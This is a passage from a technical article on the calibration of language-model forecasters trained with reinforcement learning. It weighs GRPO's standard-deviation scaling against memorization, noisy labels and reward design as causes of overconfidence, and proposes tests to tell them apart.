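The division can explain a forecaster's overconfidence only if the training code used it, and papers that publish calibration results don't always report whether it did. Several recent forecasting systems were trained without the division. Their results show how well calibrated a forecaster can become without it, and any miscalibration that remains in them must have other causes.

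### Forecasters trained without the division

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 yes/no questions that an automated pipeline generated from news articles. They used the log reward and mean-centred GRPO with groups of four. Training apparently took a single pass through the questions, in 160 batches of 32. They then tested the model on 500 later questions from the same pipeline and on 293 human-written questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus.

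| Test set | ECE, untrained | ECE, trained | Brier score, untrained | Brier score, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated questions | 0.173 | 0.060 | 0.243 | 0.198 |
| Metaculus questions | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.247 | 0.179 |

The trained model's ECE on the generated questions is close to the lowest value that a test of this size can show. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an ECE above zero, because chance makes the observed frequency in each bin differ from the true rate. With ten bins and Brier scores like these, chance alone gives an ECE of up to about 0.05 on 500 questions and 0.06 on 293 (calculated here, not published). The ECE of 0.104 on Metaculus is higher, so some miscalibration probably remains on those questions, and group scaling can't be the cause.

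*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* also used mean-centred GRPO, on a 120-billion-parameter model, and tested five strictly proper rewards on 965 held-out questions. The untrained model had an ECE of 0.110. Training lowered it to 0.043 with the log reward, 0.057 with the Brier reward and 0.095 with a reward called Beta(8,8). Repeated questions and formatting failures probably don't explain these differences, because each run used 6,400 questions, less than one pass through the training set, and at most 0.27 percent of a model's test answers were unusable.

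The shape of the reward probably explains why Beta(8,8) did worst. Its weight function $w(p)$ is proportional to $p^7(1-p)^7$, which is about 1,300 times smaller at 0.1 than at 0.5, so a model that reports 0.2 for an event with a probability of 0.1 is hardly penalized. Only 28.5 percent of the test events happened, so many true probabilities must have been low. Under mean-centred GRPO the truthful report is still optimal with this reward, but the training signal toward it is very weak at low probabilities. Each reward had a single training run in the main comparison, so part of the gap may be chance.

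The forecasting company Mantic trained the same 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?". Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes the method as GRPO-style normalization without division by the standard deviation, using the Brier reward and groups of eight. The developers found the Brier reward more stable in training than the log reward. They report only a rescaled log score, not calibration error. Training raised the score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is the score for always answering 50 percent.

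That score still limits how overconfident the model can be. In probability terms, the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the actual outcome rose from 65 to 69 percent. If the model had drifted to reporting only 0.99 and 0.01, it would have needed to favor the correct outcome on 92 percent of the questions to score 45.8. Always answering no would have been right about 77 percent of the time, judging by the post's score for a constant forecast. A complete drift to certainty is therefore unlikely, but there could be a moderate bias.

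None of these three projects reports a matching run with group scaling, so they don't measure how much harm the division would have done.

### Eight days of live questions

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained forecasters on events that had not yet happened. Each evening the system posed 500 yes/no questions due to resolve the next day. The model searched the web and gave four forecasts per question, which the system stored until it could look up the outcome. On average, 36 percent of the questions had no retrievable outcome when the system checked, and the researchers discarded them, so eight days of training used about 2,600 questions.

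The researchers trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with the Brier reward, and gave unusable answers a reward of −1. They tested every daily version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally improved over the eight days, as did the Brier score and ECE.

Han and colleagues cite *DeepSeekMath* for GRPO and don't say whether they kept the division. They probably did, because the original formula includes it and their software extends verl, which applied it by default in its 2025 versions. Their ECE could still have improved with the division, because the untrained models' probabilities may have been far from the true ones.

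Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1 and an untrained model's reports cluster around 0.4. The gap between the reports and the true probability is 0.30, and the expected Brier score is 0.09 worse than for a truthful report. With group scaling, the tilted target is 0.07, so the update moves the reports in the right direction. If they drift all the way to 0, the gap is 0.10 and the expected Brier score is only 0.01 worse than for a truthful report. Both measures have improved, even though the model now assigns zero probability to an event that happens 10% of the time.

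This kind of improvement is most likely if most questions resolve no and the untrained model overestimates the chance of yes. One published example question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84 or 85 degrees on a given day, which is a narrow range. If many questions are like that, the ECE would fall as the reports drifted towards 0 and approached the true probabilities, then rise once they had passed them. With mean-centred GRPO, the ECE would fall and then level off.

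The models could also search prediction markets such as Polymarket. A model that learns to copy a market price will become better calibrated regardless of how the program computes the advantage. Han and colleagues acknowledge that market prices may help the models and leave the question to later work. Their result shows that training on live outcomes can improve weak forecasters, but it isn't evidence for or against group scaling.

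### Win probabilities in American football

Training on outcomes made calibration worse in Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*. At any point in an NFL game, their 7-billion-parameter model states the probability that the team in possession will win. The betting market provides an independent estimate for comparison.

Singh and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. Each play's label is a single noisy result, so the reward pulls the model towards whichever team happened to win. Training also makes the reasoning before the forecast incoherent. To reduce the noise, they score each forecast against an empirical win rate, the share of past teams in a similar situation that went on to win. To avoid the incoherent reasoning, they either have the model answer without reasoning or use a gradient mask, which applies the update only to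 the tokens outside the reasoning.

With the win-rate reward and direct answers, the model became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a much stronger general-purpose model that had no special training. The trained model's Brier score matched those of the stronger model and a simple table of win rates. The market was slightly more accurate, which the researchers attribute to live information the other forecasters didn't have.

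The abstract omits how the advantage was computed. Under mean-centred GRPO, noisy outcomes slow training and make the forecasts erratic, but they don't push the forecasts towards certainty. Group scaling does, so if it was used, it could account for some or all of the lost calibration.

Using empirical win rates fixed the overconfidence, but this doesn't show whether noise or the division caused it. Like the probability estimates that Bereket and Leskovec discuss as targets, an empirical win rate doesn't depend on who won a particular game, so it would also remove the distortion from the division.

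There are also far fewer independent outcomes than plays, because each game has well over a hundred plays but only one winner. Distinguishing a win rate of 0.70 from one of 0.65 by one standard error takes 84 independent outcomes, so it needs plays from 84 different games. If a batch contains many plays from the same game, one result moves all of them together. That would make calibration unstable even without the division.

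Reasoning can also break down without the division. The model that Turtel and colleagues trained on Polymarket questions with mean-centred GRPO, which omits the division, also produced gibberish. The division could make the problem worse, though, because it gives full weight to groups whose forecasts are nearly the same, where differences in the reasoning are mostly unrelated to the score.

Training the model on the real outcomes twice, with and without the division, would distinguish between the explanations. This would work best with direct answers, which contain no reasoning to damage. If the run without the division is calibrated, noise was not the main problem. The answer matters beyond football because training on win rates requires a large record of similar situations. Such records exist for NFL plays but not for most questions about elections, wars or product launches, so models that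 forecast those events usually have to train on single outcomes.

### Other routes to overconfidence

A model that sees the same question again can memorize the answer, which is why Turtel and colleagues stopped after one pass. Once the model remembers that an event happened, reporting 1 is the best response to that question under any proper score. This becomes harmful if the model carries the habit of reporting extreme probabilities over to new questions.

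Something similar can happen on the first pass if the model already knew the outcome from its original training. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, call this the knowledge cut-off problem and say it greatly limits the usable data. They add that similar events are rare, so a model has few chances to average out the noise. A yes/no question is easy to answer correctly by luck, so a model can be rewarded without learning to reason well.

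Single-pass training on new events avoids most of this. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a forecaster that searches for its own evidence, using one pass over about 2,100 questions. Its ECE on test questions fell from 0.099 to 0.065 when it could see the market price, and from 0.170 to 0.103 in a run without the price or the search tool.

But repeated passes don't always lead to overconfidence. In Bereket and Leskovec's gene experiment, all four models went through the questions equally often, and only the one trained with group scaling became badly overconfident.

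Under mean-centred GRPO, a penalty for answers without a valid probability doesn't change the order of the usable ones. With group scaling, a harsh penalty works against overconfidence. Suppose three rollouts report about 0.7 and a fourth is unusable and gets a reward of −1. The unusable answer is 0.91 below the others if the event happens and 0.51 below if it doesn't, so the spread is now wider when the event happens. Dividing by the spread then gives more weight to the unlikely outcome, and the tilted target is about 0.57 instead of above 0.7. If the unusable answer gets −0.25 instead, the gaps are 0.16 and 0.24, and the target is about 0.78.

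A penalty could still cause overconfidence indirectly. If careful, hedged reasoning more often runs past the length limit, the penalty will favour short, confident answers. Comparing the length and confidence of usable answers would show whether this is happening.

Antunes and colleagues expect a model to become overconfident if its reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, because that reward trains accuracy, not honest probabilities. Damani and colleagues trained a model only on correctness, and its poor calibration fits this expectation.

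A mixture of accuracy and a proper score can be safe or unsafe, depending on how the program measures accuracy. If it adds a bonus for being on the right side of one half, the truthful report stays optimal, because the zero–one score is itself proper. If the bonus is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, the optimum moves. With a Brier reward and a bonus of size $\lambda$, the expected reward is highest at

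$$p=q+\lambda\,(q-\tfrac12).$$

At $q=0.7$, a bonus with $\lambda=0.5$ makes 0.8 the best report, and a bonus with $\lambda=1$ makes it 0.9. This shift is fixed, whereas the drift under group scaling grows as the model becomes more confident.

### Telling the causes apart

Training the same model without the division is the most direct check. A developer can continue training from one saved version of the model twice, once with the division and once without. In Ye and colleagues' runs, the gap was clear within 39 steps. Any penalty for drifting from the reference model should be set to zero in both runs, because dropping the division changes how strongly that penalty acts.

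Another check needs no new training. For every question, the program can compute both score spreads, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$, and record the ratio $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$. If the reports for a question average 0.9, the ratio should be about 9, and the division is a plausible cause of any overconfidence there. If the ratios are close to 1 on most questions, the cause is something else. Stored forecasts from old runs are enough if they include every answer in each group, even the unusable ones, because those also change the spreads.

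Comparing a model's forecasts on training and held-out questions shows whether its overconfidence comes from group scaling or from memorized outcomes. Forecasts made when the model first sees a training question are as good a test as held-out ones, since it hasn't yet learned from the outcome. Suppose a model reports 95 percent for many events. If group scaling made it overconfident, perhaps 80 percent of those events happen, both in the held-out set and among training questions at first sight. If it memorized outcomes, nearly all of the events it rates at 95 percent happen when it has already trained on the question, but a much smaller share happen in the held-out set.

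| Suspected cause | Group scaling off | Training and held-out questions | Other sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group scaling | Overconfidence mostly disappears | Overconfident on both | $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$ far above 1 for high reports and far below 1 for low ones |
| Repeated questions | Remains | Overconfident only on held-out questions | Starts with the second pass |
| Bonus proportional to the probability of the outcome | Remains | Overconfident on both | Disappears without the bonus |
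| Too few independent outcomes | Remains | Worse on held-out questions | Some reports too extreme, others not extreme enough |

These comparisons need a large enough test set, because on 300 questions an ECE of 0.06 could be chance. ECE also doesn't distinguish reports that are too extreme from reports that are too cautious. Average confidence minus accuracy, as calculated earlier for the gene questions, is more informative. It is positive if the model is overconfident, and its standard error on 300 questions is at most about 0.03.
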